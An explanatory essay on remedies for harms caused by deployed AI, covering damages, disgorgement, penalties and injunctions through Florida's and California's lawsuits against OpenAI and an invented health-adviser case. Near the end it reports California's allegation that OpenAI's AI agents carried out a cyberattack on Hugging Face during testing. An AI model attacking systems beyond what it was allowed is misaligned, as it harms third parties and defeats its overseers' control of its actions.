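# Designing remedies for harms caused by deployed AI systems

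## What can an AI company be made to pay, and why?

A legal remedy is what a court or regulator orders after finding that someone broke the law or injured another person. When a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system causes the injury, the remedy is usually money. A court can base the amount on what the victim lost or what the company gained, and it can add a further sum as punishment. A company that expects to pay for the injuries its product causes has a reason to prevent them, an effect that economists and lawyers call deterrence. The strength of this effect depends on how courts calculate the payment and how often anyone manages to collect it.

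One recent lawsuit seeks most of the available remedies. On 1 June 2026 James Uthmeier, the attorney general of Florida, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier called it the first such suit by any state, the Associated Press (2026) reported; California has since sued OpenAI too. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and foster addiction in teenagers. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the allegations also include dangerous medical advice.

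OpenAI rejects the gravest charge, which concerns a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. A spokesperson said ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the company maintains that the chatbot only provided information already widely available online. The allegations are unproven. A federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

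Florida asks for damages (including "treble and punitive damages"), disgorgement, civil penalties and an injunction. Of the common remedies, it omits only statutory damages.

| Remedy | What sets the amount | Who gets the money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The victim's loss | The victim | Compensation |
| Disgorgement | The company's gain from wrongful conduct | Usually the victims | Deterrence, by removing the profit |
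| Punitive damages | The gravity of the misconduct, often up to a legal limit | The victim, on top of compensation | Punishment and deterrence |
| Statutory damages | A legally fixed sum per violation | The victim, without proof of loss | Compensation where loss is hard to prove, and deterrence |
| Civil penalty | A sum, often per violation | The state | Punishment and deterrence |
| Injunction | No sum: an order to do something or to stop | Nobody | Prevention of further harm |

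### The loss and the gain

Compensatory damages are the ordinary remedy. If a user follows a chatbot's bad advice and loses $100,000 in treatment costs and missed wages, the company owes that user $100,000. Under the statute in the Florida Senate's *Remedies of enforcing authority* (2023), the state's attorney general may sue on behalf of consumers for their actual damages, and a judge may order the company to reimburse them.

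Disgorgement requires a company to give up what it gained from wrongful conduct, whatever the victims lost. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, sought more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. Sripetch objected that the SEC had no evidence that investors had lost money. In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the SEC did not need such evidence. When a wrongdoer profits without leaving anyone measurably poorer, courts have traditionally taken the profit away rather than let the wrongdoer keep it.

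The Court set limits on disgorgement in an earlier case, *Liu v. SEC* (2020). The SEC could take only net profits, and it had to return the money to wronged investors instead of paying it into the Treasury. The SEC argues that a later statute freed it from the duty to find victims to pay. These rules of federal securities law do not bind a Florida judge applying Florida consumer law, but they give a fair idea of what American courts mean by "disgorgement".

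Florida's own statute oddly combines the two measures. A company that broke the consumer law through a genuine error, despite having reasonable procedures to avoid it, owes at most the amount it gained from the violation. So a careful company that causes a large loss by mistake can owe nothing under that section if it gained nothing.

### Payments meant to punish

Punitive damages are paid to the victim on top of compensation, which can look strange because compensation already covers the victim's full loss. The justification must therefore be the payment's effect on the company and on other companies watching.

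Florida heavily restricts punitive damages. A plaintiff must show a judge evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence before adding a claim for them. The law firm RumbergerKirk describes a case in which a patient's expert called a doctor's treatment "way outside" the accepted standard, and the patient alleged that the doctor had chosen it to increase his fee. The trial judge allowed the punitive claim, but an appeal court rejected it because neither point amounted to gross negligence or intent. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) say the issue for AI companies is whether they knew of the danger and released the product anyway. They add that the companies that warn most honestly about their products also create the most evidence against themselves.

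Florida also caps punitive damages. The general cap, given in the Florida Senate's *Punitive damages; limitation* (2013), is three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. According to the statute's text on the legal website FindLaw, the cap rises to four times or $2 million for some worse conduct, and there is no cap if the defendant specifically intended to harm the victim and did so. For a loss of $100,000, the general rule therefore allows up to $500,000 in punitive damages and $600,000 in total. This is a multiplier of six, meaning that the court multiplies the proven loss by six to reach the total payment. Treble damages, which Florida also requests, are a multiplier of three.

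American courts award punitive damages, while most European legal systems limit private claimants to compensation for their losses and leave punishment to regulators and criminal courts.

The public counterpart is a civil penalty, which Florida's consumer law sets at up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Under the Florida Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023), the money goes into the state's general revenue, and a judge may waive the penalty for a company that has already compensated the people it injured. A single $10,000 penalty is negligible for OpenAI, which Florida says investors value at over $850 billion, but the total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. A judge who found one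 wilful violation for each of 10,000 children could impose up to $100 million. New Mexico's penalty against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, raised the same counting problem.

Legislators fix statutory damages per violation in advance, as they do civil penalties, but the victim keeps the money. Under American copyright law, for example, an author can claim a set amount for each copied work without proving any lost sales. Anthropic paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle claims under that law, the largest copyright settlement in history according to VandeHei and Allen.

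### Orders to stop

With an injunction, the judge doesn't have to put a price on the harm, but the order can cost the company far more than any of the payments. On 28 September 2026, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case is running. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists what the state wants: no development of new OpenAI models without independent safety guardrails, no access to ChatGPT for minors in Florida, and an end to the techniques the chatbot uses to prolong conversations. Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed this kind of restraint.

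Because an injunction is such a blunt remedy, Florida also has to explain why money would not be enough. It alleges that the conduct will continue to cause irreparable injury that damages cannot adequately remedy. If judges in the state accept such an argument, the consumer statute allows them to restrict a defendant's future business or even order an enterprise to dissolve.

### Fault, and who answers for it

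A company owes none of these payments until a court finds it liable, and courts have two main rules for deciding that. Under negligence, the company must pay only if it did not take reasonable care, while under strict liability it must pay for harm it caused even if it did. Florida pleads both. On the negligence counts, it has to show carelessness, such as inadequate testing. On the strict liability counts, it has to show instead that ChatGPT is a defective product, either because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or because its dangers outweigh its benefits. In practice the two can require similar proof, since Florida tries to prove the defect partly by pointing to safer designs that OpenAI could have chosen, which is also how one would try to prove carelessness. Strict product liability also covers only products, and in three separate suits over the university shooting,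 OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If judges agree, plaintiffs will have to rely much more on negligence.

Plaintiffs may also have more than one company to sue. The developer trains the AI model, and the deployer is the company or public body that puts an AI system to use, such as a hospital that licenses a model to answer patients' questions. OpenAI both trains ChatGPT and offers it directly to the public, so Florida does not need to divide the blame between a developer and a deployer, as other plaintiffs will. VandeHei and Allen expect businesses that only use powerful AI systems to face substantial penalties too when those systems do damage.

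### The health adviser

We can compare the remedies using an invented case with round numbers. A company developed and deployed an AI health adviser. People describe their symptoms, and the adviser tells them whether to see a doctor. Occasionally it tells someone who is seriously ill that they don't need to.

The company could add a safeguard, say a second system that checks each conversation for signs of an emergency and sends doubtful cases to a nurse. The figures are:

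- The safeguard would cost $2 million a year.
- It would prevent 100 injuries a year, each causing a loss of $100,000, or $10 million in all.
- The company leaves it out and saves the $2 million.
- One injured person in ten traces the injury to the adviser and obtains payment.

The safeguard is worth having for society as a whole, since $2 million would avert $10 million of harm. A company that knew these figures and still left it out would have trouble claiming to have taken reasonable care, so it should be liable under either rule. The example is designed this way so that the only open question is the size and likelihood of the payment.

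Florida alleges something similar. The state says that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing users' healthcare. It also says that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-4o, to about a week so that it could launch a day before an expected Google announcement (PPC Land, 2026). If true, OpenAI skipped a safeguard for commercial gain, though nobody has put a dollar figure on the safeguard or the gain.

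The one in ten is also an assumption. The true share might be low, because a patient whose infection spread after two days of false reassurance might have become just as ill anyway, and few people would think of blaming the chatbot, let alone hire a lawyer. Good figures are scarce even for better-known harms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

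### Untraced injuries and undiscovered practices

A company can escape payment in two ways. Victims may not trace their injuries to it, and the tracing rate is the share of injuries that they do trace and that the company pays for. The company's harmful practice, here running the adviser without its safeguard, may also stay hidden, and the discovery probability is the chance that it comes to light.

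In the health-adviser case the one in ten is a tracing rate, and a low tracing rate is compatible with near-certain discovery. Suppose each of the 100 injured people has an independent one-in-ten chance of tracing the injury. The chance that not one of them succeeds is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 1 in 38,000. Somebody will almost certainly sue, and that person's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents. Nine-tenths of the injuries go unpaid all the same. (The chances might not be independent, of course. If the injuries all look like ordinary illness, perhaps nobody suspects anything, and a company can also settle the few claims it does face in secret.)

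In the reverse case, every victim can be traced but the wrongdoing is unlikely to be discovered. The company has hidden the engineers' memo that recommended the safeguard, and there is one chance in ten that a former employee gives it to a journalist. If that never happens, nobody is paid. If it does, the company's stored conversations identify everyone who received the bad advice, and all 100 collect. On average the company still pays for ten injuries in every hundred. But the judge, who saw only a tenth of the harm and had to estimate the rest when the tracing rate was low, now sees all of it and has to bear in mind the other companies whose memos never leaked.

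Both kinds of uncertainty can apply at once, and their probabilities then multiply. If the practice has a 50% chance of being discovered, and victims then trace one injury in ten, the company can expect to pay for one injury in twenty.

Compensatory damages require a victim who can prove an individual case, so they fall as the tracing rate falls. Disgorgement and civil penalties depend mainly on proof of the practice. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Florida based its complaint largely on news articles and other public reports. The state can ask for a penalty for each deceptive act without first finding every person ChatGPT harmed.

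## When is paying for the loss enough?

In theory, compensatory damages alone can make a company as careful as it should be, if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the model that economists use to show this.

### The accident model

A company chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers the chance of an accident, P(x), and an accident causes harm worth h. The expected harm is P(x)·h, so the total cost to society is:

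x + P(x)·h

The best level of care minimizes this sum. Some accidents will usually still happen at that level, because beyond it another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm.

A company that never has to pay for accidents bears only x, and has little reason to spend anything on care unless its customers notice the danger and leave. If it must pay damages equal to h after every accident, its expected costs rise to x + P(x)·h. Its costs then equal society's, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is also cheapest for society, and no official has to work out how much testing the company should do. But if damages are set below h, the company spends too little on care, and if they are set above h, it wastes money on precautions or withholds a useful product.

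In the health-adviser case, the company can either install the $2 million safeguard or leave it out and cause 100 more injuries, a loss of $10 million.

| Company's choice | Cost of safeguard | Expected damages for the 100 injuries | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the safeguard | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Leave it out, every injury traced | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Leave it out, one injury in ten traced | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

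If victims trace every injury, the company saves $8 million by installing the safeguard. If they trace one in ten, it saves $1 million by leaving it out, although the victims lose just as much. Installing the safeguard saves the company money only if victims trace more than 20% of injuries, because the expected damages then exceed its cost. A more expensive safeguard needs a higher rate. A $9 million safeguard would still be worth having for society, but the company would install it only if victims traced more than 90% of injuries.

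### Negligence, strict liability and how much AI is deployed

In the model, strict liability and negligence both lead the company to take the best level of care. Under strict liability, it does so because it pays for every accident. Under negligence, it does so because it then pays nothing, assuming judges set the standard of reasonable care correctly.

Under strict liability, a court needs to know only the harm. Shavell points out that under negligence it must also observe how much care the company took and calculate how much it should have taken. It is a lot to assume that a court can do this for AI, because some kinds of care are almost invisible from outside, such as how attentively engineers read the results of a safety test. A negligence standard can't easily include this kind of care, but a strictly liable company still has a reason to take it.

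The two rules also differ in how much AI they lead companies to deploy. Suppose the health adviser has its safeguard, and the company considers launching it in another state. Each year, the launch would add $300,000 in profit and cause five injuries that no reasonable precaution could prevent, with losses totaling $500,000. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for these injuries, so it launches. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for them and would lose $200,000 a year, so it would not launch. Shavell shows that, in general, negligence leads companies to take the right care but do too much of the risky activity, and that the excess grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care.

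This argument for strict liability depends on the company collecting most of the benefit of its product. If the adviser also sends people with undiagnosed cancer to a doctor in time, and those people pay little or nothing for the service, the launch might be good for society even though the company would lose money. Strict liability would then keep a useful product off the market. Developers who give their models away have a similar problem because they have no price to raise to cover damages. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that the rule could curtail open-source AI development.

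Users can also prevent accidents, for example by not asking a chatbot about chest pain. In the model, users who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful, though in reality few people will risk a heart attack because they expect damages. Courts can discourage carelessness by reducing or refusing payment to careless victims, but they have more trouble controlling how much a system is used. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can make both companies and users choose the right amount of a risky activity.

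### What Europeans will be able to claim

In the model h is the whole harm, but the law recognises only some kinds of loss. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853 and usually known as the Product Liability Directive, contains an unusually clear list. A person can claim for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
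- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless the data were used for work

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A chatbot that induces a user to self-harm could lead to a claim for psychological damage, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude or cap what it owes an injured person.

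The list leaves out purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, which don't by themselves support a claim under the directive. Companies can't claim either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as purchases for their users. A business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. A customer whose agent empties a savings account must rely on contract law or some other national rule.

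The health adviser raises a further problem because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An AI company could argue that its adviser likewise only supplies information. The better answer is probably that software that generates bad advice is itself defective, and the directive expressly covers software, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

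Liability is also not fully strict, because a manufacturer escapes it by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may matter a good deal for AI models whose failures surprise their own developers. Countries can remove it. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany is keeping it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

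The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. Each country has to pass its own law, and several are late. Germany promulgated its law on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. An Austrian victim could not sue a developer directly under the new rules until the national law is in place, because a directive binds governments and not companies.

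A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other kinds of claims, including discrimination. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, and that the centre-right replied that Europe already has enough regulation.

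### Purely financial loss in the United States

American courts reach a similar result through the economic loss rule. People who suffer a financial loss without injury or damage to other property usually can't recover it through a negligence or product liability claim. In 1986 the Supreme Court rejected product liability claims over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. California's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2019 to reject claims from businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

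The $100,000 losses in the health-adviser case are not affected, because the treatment costs and missed wages result from a bodily injury. But if the same company sold an AI tax adviser whose mistakes cost each user $100,000 in penalties, those users might have only a contract claim, and the contract might limit the company's liability to the subscription fee. Exceptions exist for fraud and for some professional advice, and consumer protection statutes like Florida's can give users another basis for a claim.

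Judges defend the rule mainly on the grounds that buyers and sellers can divide financial risks by contract and that financial losses can spread almost without limit. Economists add that one firm's loss is often another's gain. If an AI booking system fails and a hotel loses $50,000 of business, its guests probably stay at the hotel next door, so society loses much less than $50,000. Making the developer pay the full amount would then deter developers more than the loss to society justifies. The economists' argument doesn't apply to losses that nobody gains from, such as a week of work that an AI agent ruins and an employee has to repeat.

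Florida's Supreme Court has limited the economic loss rule to product liability cases since 2013, so whether the rule applies to ChatGPT there depends on whether it is a product. If judges decide that chatbots are products, plaintiffs can sue under strict liability, but the rule applies. Otherwise, plaintiffs avoid the rule but have to prove negligence, including that the company owed them a duty to protect their finances.

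### The price of a death

Courts and regulators put very different values on a death. American courts mostly count what the survivors lost. In Florida, a husband or wife can claim for lost income, lost companionship and their own mental pain, but nobody can claim for the years of life the dead person lost. A few states, including Connecticut and New Mexico, allow such a claim.

Awards for a death vary enormously, and juries sometimes grant tens of millions of dollars. The US federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks is a rough guide to a more ordinary figure, because it based its payments on lost earnings and fixed sums for suffering. It paid about $2 million per death on average, or roughly $3.6 million in 2025 prices. In Germany, close relatives typically receive around €10,000 for their grief, plus compensation for any financial support they have lost.

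US agencies deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost use the value of a statistical life instead. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. Researchers derive the figure from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk, and the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions choices of jobs and consumer products. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,420 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying. On average, the added risk will kill one of them each year, and together they receive $14.2 million a year for bearing it.

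The method has weaknesses, because workers may not know the risks they run, and people who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than others do. The figure also doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $14.2 million. But it is the right kind of figure for deterrence, because an AI company deciding whether to add a safeguard is also choosing a small risk for each of many people.

If a company expects to pay $3.6 million per death, it will spend up to $3.6 million to prevent one. By the agencies' measure, it should spend up to $14.2 million. The company won't install a safeguard that costs between those amounts per death prevented, even though the safeguard is worth having and even if families trace every death and collect in full. Its incentive to prevent deaths is the same as if it paid the full $14.2 million for only one death in four.

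The gap can be even wider for children, who have no income and support nobody. In 2024, America's consumer product regulator instead valued a child's life at twice an adult's, up to about $26 million, but it dropped that policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

Courts could award the higher figure, but a payment large enough to deter may be far more than the family needs as compensation. Parents rarely insure a child's life for millions, which suggests they wouldn't choose to pay for that much cover, yet as customers they would pay for it through higher prices. One solution is to give the family its compensation and make the company pay the rest to the state.

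### Why the payment falls short

Loss-based payment falls short when harm is untraced or unrecoverable, or when the defendant cannot pay. Tracing harm is especially hard with AI. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that people who suffer discrimination in hiring or lending may struggle to prove, or even recognise, that an AI system was responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that such gaps in evidence weaken deterrence as well as compensation. The EU directive helps somewhat, since judges can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But it does not help victims who never suspect the AI system. Courts could instead multiply the payments to those who do sue.

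Unrecoverable harm includes the tax adviser's penalties, most of the value of a lost life, and much of the distress people suffer when a company misuses their data. It further reduces what a company expects to pay when victims trace only some of their injuries. Suppose victims of the health adviser trace half their injuries to it. The company expects to pay $5 million and installs the safeguard. If they instead trace every injury but can recover damages for only 30% of the harm, the company expects to pay $3 million and still installs it. If they trace half their injuries and can recover damages for only 30% of that harm, the company expects to pay $1.5 million and doesn't install the safeguard.

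A company's inability to pay matters most for rare disasters. Suppose that, without the $2 million safeguard, the adviser had a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm all at once. The expected harm is again $10 million a year. But a company worth $100 million can lose at most $100 million, so its expected payment is only $1 million a year. Because the safeguard costs more than this, the company leaves it out, even if every victim can trace the injury and the whole loss is legally recoverable.

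## When does taking the profit work better?

Untraced injuries reduce what a company pays in compensation, but they don't have to reduce disgorgement. A judge who finds that a company profited from wrongful conduct can take the whole profit after hearing from one victim or none. This helps only if the practice comes to light and the judge can work out what the company gained, both of which can be difficult with AI companies.

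### One successful claim

In the health-adviser case, the company gains $2 million a year by leaving out the safeguard. Suppose it has hidden the evidence, so that the practice has only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. The company then expects to lose 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000, through disgorgement. It still keeps $1.8 million on average, so disgorgement alone doesn't deter it from leaving the safeguard out.

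Suppose instead that the company has hidden nothing, and each of the 100 victims has an independent one-in-ten chance of tracing the injury. At least one will almost certainly succeed. If one successful claim is enough to expose the practice, the company expects to lose all but about $53 of its $2 million gain, whereas compensation alone would cost it only $1 million.

| Tracing rate | Expected compensation | Chance of at least one successful claim | Expected disgorgement |
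|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 million | 63% | $1.27 million |
| 5% | $0.5 million | 99.4% | $1.99 million |
| 10% | $1 million | 99.997% | $2 million |
| 20% | $2 million | Almost 100% | $2 million |
| 50% | $5 million | Almost 100% | $2 million |

Disgorgement takes more from the company than compensation does whenever victims trace less than 20% of injuries. But it can never take more than $2 million, which is also what the safeguard costs, so at best the company is indifferent to installing it. Adding compensation can give the company a reason to install it. If victims trace 10% of injuries, a company that has to give up its gain and also pay the victims who sue expects to lose $3 million, so it installs the safeguard. This works only if the judge doesn't deduct the compensation as a business expense when calculating the profit, because the total would then fall back to $2 million.

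The table also assumes that somebody can claim the profit. A patient who wins a negligence case normally gets compensation only for their own injury. Usually a regulator or an attorney general has to claim the profit, and they may not hear of the case if the company settles it quietly.

### Small mistakes about the gain

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that judges' mistakes about the gain are more dangerous than their mistakes about the harm. If someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and the court puts the gain at $950, the person still makes $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If a judge put the health-adviser company's $2 million gain at $1.9 million, the company would keep $100,000 and cause $10 million of harm. Compensation leaves much more room for error. If every injury were traced, a judge could underestimate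 the harm by half and still charge the company $5 million, more than enough to make it install the safeguard.

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the difference with an imaginary population of one million people, each considering a harmful act. Each person's gain and the harm they would cause are both between $1 and $100, and independent of each other. Ideally, people would act only when their gain exceeds the harm, and total gains would then exceed total harms by $16.665 million. The courts make people pay for negligent acts but can misjudge each gain and each harm by up to $1. People know these errors in advance.

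- If the courts take the gain, the benefit to society falls by 32%, to $11.270 million.
- If they charge for the harm, it falls by less than 1%, to $16.658 million.

The courts underestimate the gain of roughly a third of these people, who then go ahead however much damage they do. A $1 mistake about the harm matters only when the gain and the harm are almost equal, and then little is at stake. Even when Polinsky and Shavell assume the courts can misjudge the harm by up to $25, society loses only 4% of the benefit if the courts charge for the harm, compared with 35% if they take the gain. Charging for the harm also works better than taking the gain when people can't predict the courts' mistakes.

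They find a different problem under strict liability. If a developer lost its whole profit whenever its product injured anyone, however careful it had been, it would have no reason to sell even a product that did far more good than harm. Disgorgement therefore makes sense only for profit from wrongdoing.

The comparison assumes, though, that courts overestimate the harm as often as they underestimate it. When most injuries go untraced, compensation is almost always too low. Suppose victims in the same imaginary population could collect for only a tenth of the harm. Anyone whose gain exceeded a tenth of the harm would go ahead, and the benefit to society would fall by about 82%, to roughly $3 million. Taking the gain, with its $1 mistakes, would do much better, provided every harmful act was detected.

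Polinsky and Shavell also suggest taking the gain plus an extra amount to cover likely underestimates. A judge who put the health-adviser company's gain at $1.9 million and added 25% would order it to pay $2.375 million, enough to deter the company if discovery is nearly certain. The payment could still be well below the harm, which they see as an advantage because litigation is expensive. In the American injury cases they cite, which exclude car accidents, legal fees and related expenses came to nearly a dollar for every dollar of liability.

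### When the company might never have to pay

A margin of 25% is no help if the practice has only one chance in ten of coming to light. Cooter and Porat (2015), in *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, propose a formula for this problem:

damages = gain from the skipped precaution ÷ probability of liability

For the health-adviser company with the hidden memo, this is $2 million divided by 0.1, or $20 million. The company has a one-in-ten chance of paying it, so on average it loses the $2 million it saved.

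The same formula applies when an act only might cause harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that brings in $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. Someone who must give up the $100 only if the harm happens still expects to keep $50 on average, so they go ahead. Dividing the $100 by the 50% chance raises the payment to $200 and removes the expected profit. If skipping a $2 million safeguard creates a 1-in-100 chance of a $1 billion disaster, the formula sets damages at $200 million, a fifth of the loss.

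Cooter and Porat (2024), in *Disgorgement for Accidents*, call this the minimum liability that gives injurers the right incentive to take care. If all 100 patients collected, the company would owe each of them $20,000 instead of $100,000, and would still have nothing to gain by leaving the safeguard out. Cooter and Porat acknowledge that their formula departs from current law. They describe three versions of it that create the same incentives but require different information, so a court can choose the one for which it has evidence.

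Patients would have good reason to object, since each would bear $80,000 of uncompensated loss. The lower payments also change how much people use AI. Cooter and Porat expect companies to do more of the risky activity and potential victims to do less. A company that had installed every worthwhile safeguard would owe nothing for skipped precautions, so it would expand too far, as it would under negligence. Patients who knew they would recover only a fifth of their losses might stop using the adviser, or at least check its advice with a nurse.

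If a judge had to estimate the probability of liability, my main doubt would be that the company may know it far better than the court does. Suppose the judge assumes one chance in ten, but the company has hidden its memo so well that the true figure is 8%. The company expects to pay 0.08 × $20 million, or $1.6 million, and leaves the safeguard out. The formula sets damages so that the company just breaks even, so any underestimate of the gain or overestimate of the probability makes them too low to deter it. Cooter and Porat accept that the smaller payments can either shrink or magnify the effect of mistakes. Dividing the whole $10 million harm by 0.1 would give damages of $100 million, which would deter the company even if its true chance of paying were only 3%.

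### The gain of a company that loses money

An AI developer can run at a loss for years while it pays to train its next model, so a judge may find no profit to take. Suppose the health adviser brings in $30 million a year in subscriptions and costs $31 million to run, but leaving out the safeguard let the company launch three months earlier. The earlier launch gave the company a lead over a rival and added $50 million to its valuation.

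| Possible meaning of "gain" | Amount in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | None: a loss of $1 million | The company keeps everything it saved |
| Revenue | $30 million | Most of it would have come in anyway |
| Cost of the skipped safeguard | $2 million | It ignores the value of launching early |
| Lead over rivals | $50 million | The judge has to estimate what would otherwise have happened |

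The right measure for deterrence is how much better off the company is than if it had behaved properly, not its net profit. The company lost $1 million, but it would have lost $3 million with the safeguard, so leaving the safeguard out made it $2 million better off.

Revenue is easy to prove, but the company has already spent it. Most customers would have subscribed to the safer adviser too, so an order to give up all $30 million would take far more than the company gained from its misconduct. Such an order might be justified as a punishment, or if the product should never have been sold.

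The cost of the skipped safeguard, which Cooter and Porat use in their formula, is probably the most practical measure. A plaintiff can look for it in budgets, supplier quotes and the engineers' own proposals. Environmental law has a precedent. Polinsky and Shavell cite an American statute that sets penalties for some polluters at no less than the economic value of the delay in complying. But they also warn that a regulator can underestimate the cost of pollution control. And a company that skips safety work is often trying to save time as much as money. If OpenAI did rush the safety evaluation of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google, as Florida alleges, the testers' wages it saved may have been trivial next to the value of launching first. If a judge takes only the $2 million in the example and leaves the company its $50 million lead, the next company will skip the safeguard too.

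Courts have tried to value this kind of lead in trade secret cases. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld $140 million in damages against Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company whose employees had taken confidential documents from Epic Systems, an American maker of health-records software. The award represented the research and development costs that Tata avoided, and Epic did not have to show that it had lost sales. In 2023 another federal appeals court threw out a $285 million award for avoided development costs against the technology company Syntel, because the secrets had kept their value to their owner and an injunction already stopped Syntel from using them. A plaintiff can therefore argue that a lead is a gain, but some courts may disagree, and neither case was about skipped safety work.

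### What American courts allow

These choices have practical consequences under the Supreme Court's net-profit rule in *Liu v. SEC*. Charles Liu and his wife raised nearly $27 million from Chinese investors for a cancer treatment centre in California that they never built. The lower court ordered them to repay almost all of it. The Supreme Court said that lease payments and medical equipment might be deductible as legitimate expenses, but that costs that merely kept a fraud going would not be.

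For an AI developer, the equivalent dispute would be about the cost of computing power and salaries. If a judge deducts the full cost of training a model from its revenue, a developer with a loss-making model owes nothing. The developer would have a strong argument for the deduction, because most of that spending goes into a real product. A state that wants a meaningful sum is better off claiming what the developer saved by skipping the safeguard, though it would have to persuade the judge that those savings count as profit.

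In *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided on 4 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court removed one obstacle to disgorgement by ruling that the SEC does not have to prove that investors lost money. It did not change the net-profit rule. *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, by Campbell, Nowak and colleagues, explains that federal appeals courts had disagreed about proof of loss. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, required it, while the First and Ninth Circuits did not. The Supreme Court left several other questions open. According to Lowenstein's *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to ask whether disgorgement now gives defendants a constitutional right to a jury. If it does, federal agencies will find the remedy slower and less predictable. That right does not apply in state courts,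 where Florida and California are suing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and is the obvious federal agency to pursue a chatbot maker, has less power than the SEC. For decades it asked federal judges directly to order companies to repay customers or give up profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a judge had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that the statute the FTC relied on allows injunctions and not such payments. The FTC can still obtain refunds and damages for consumers, but if a company has broken no specific FTC rule, the agency must first win a case in its own administrative process and then convince a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

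Under the rule, if an AI developer exaggerates how safely it tests its models, the FTC can ask a judge to stop the claims but not to take the profit they brought in. States have their own consumer statutes, and several are now using them against OpenAI.

### California's claim on OpenAI's profits

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack its AI agents carried out on another company, Hugging Face, during testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about it. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the other equitable relief includes disgorgement, and that the civil penalties would be $2,500 per violation.

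OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

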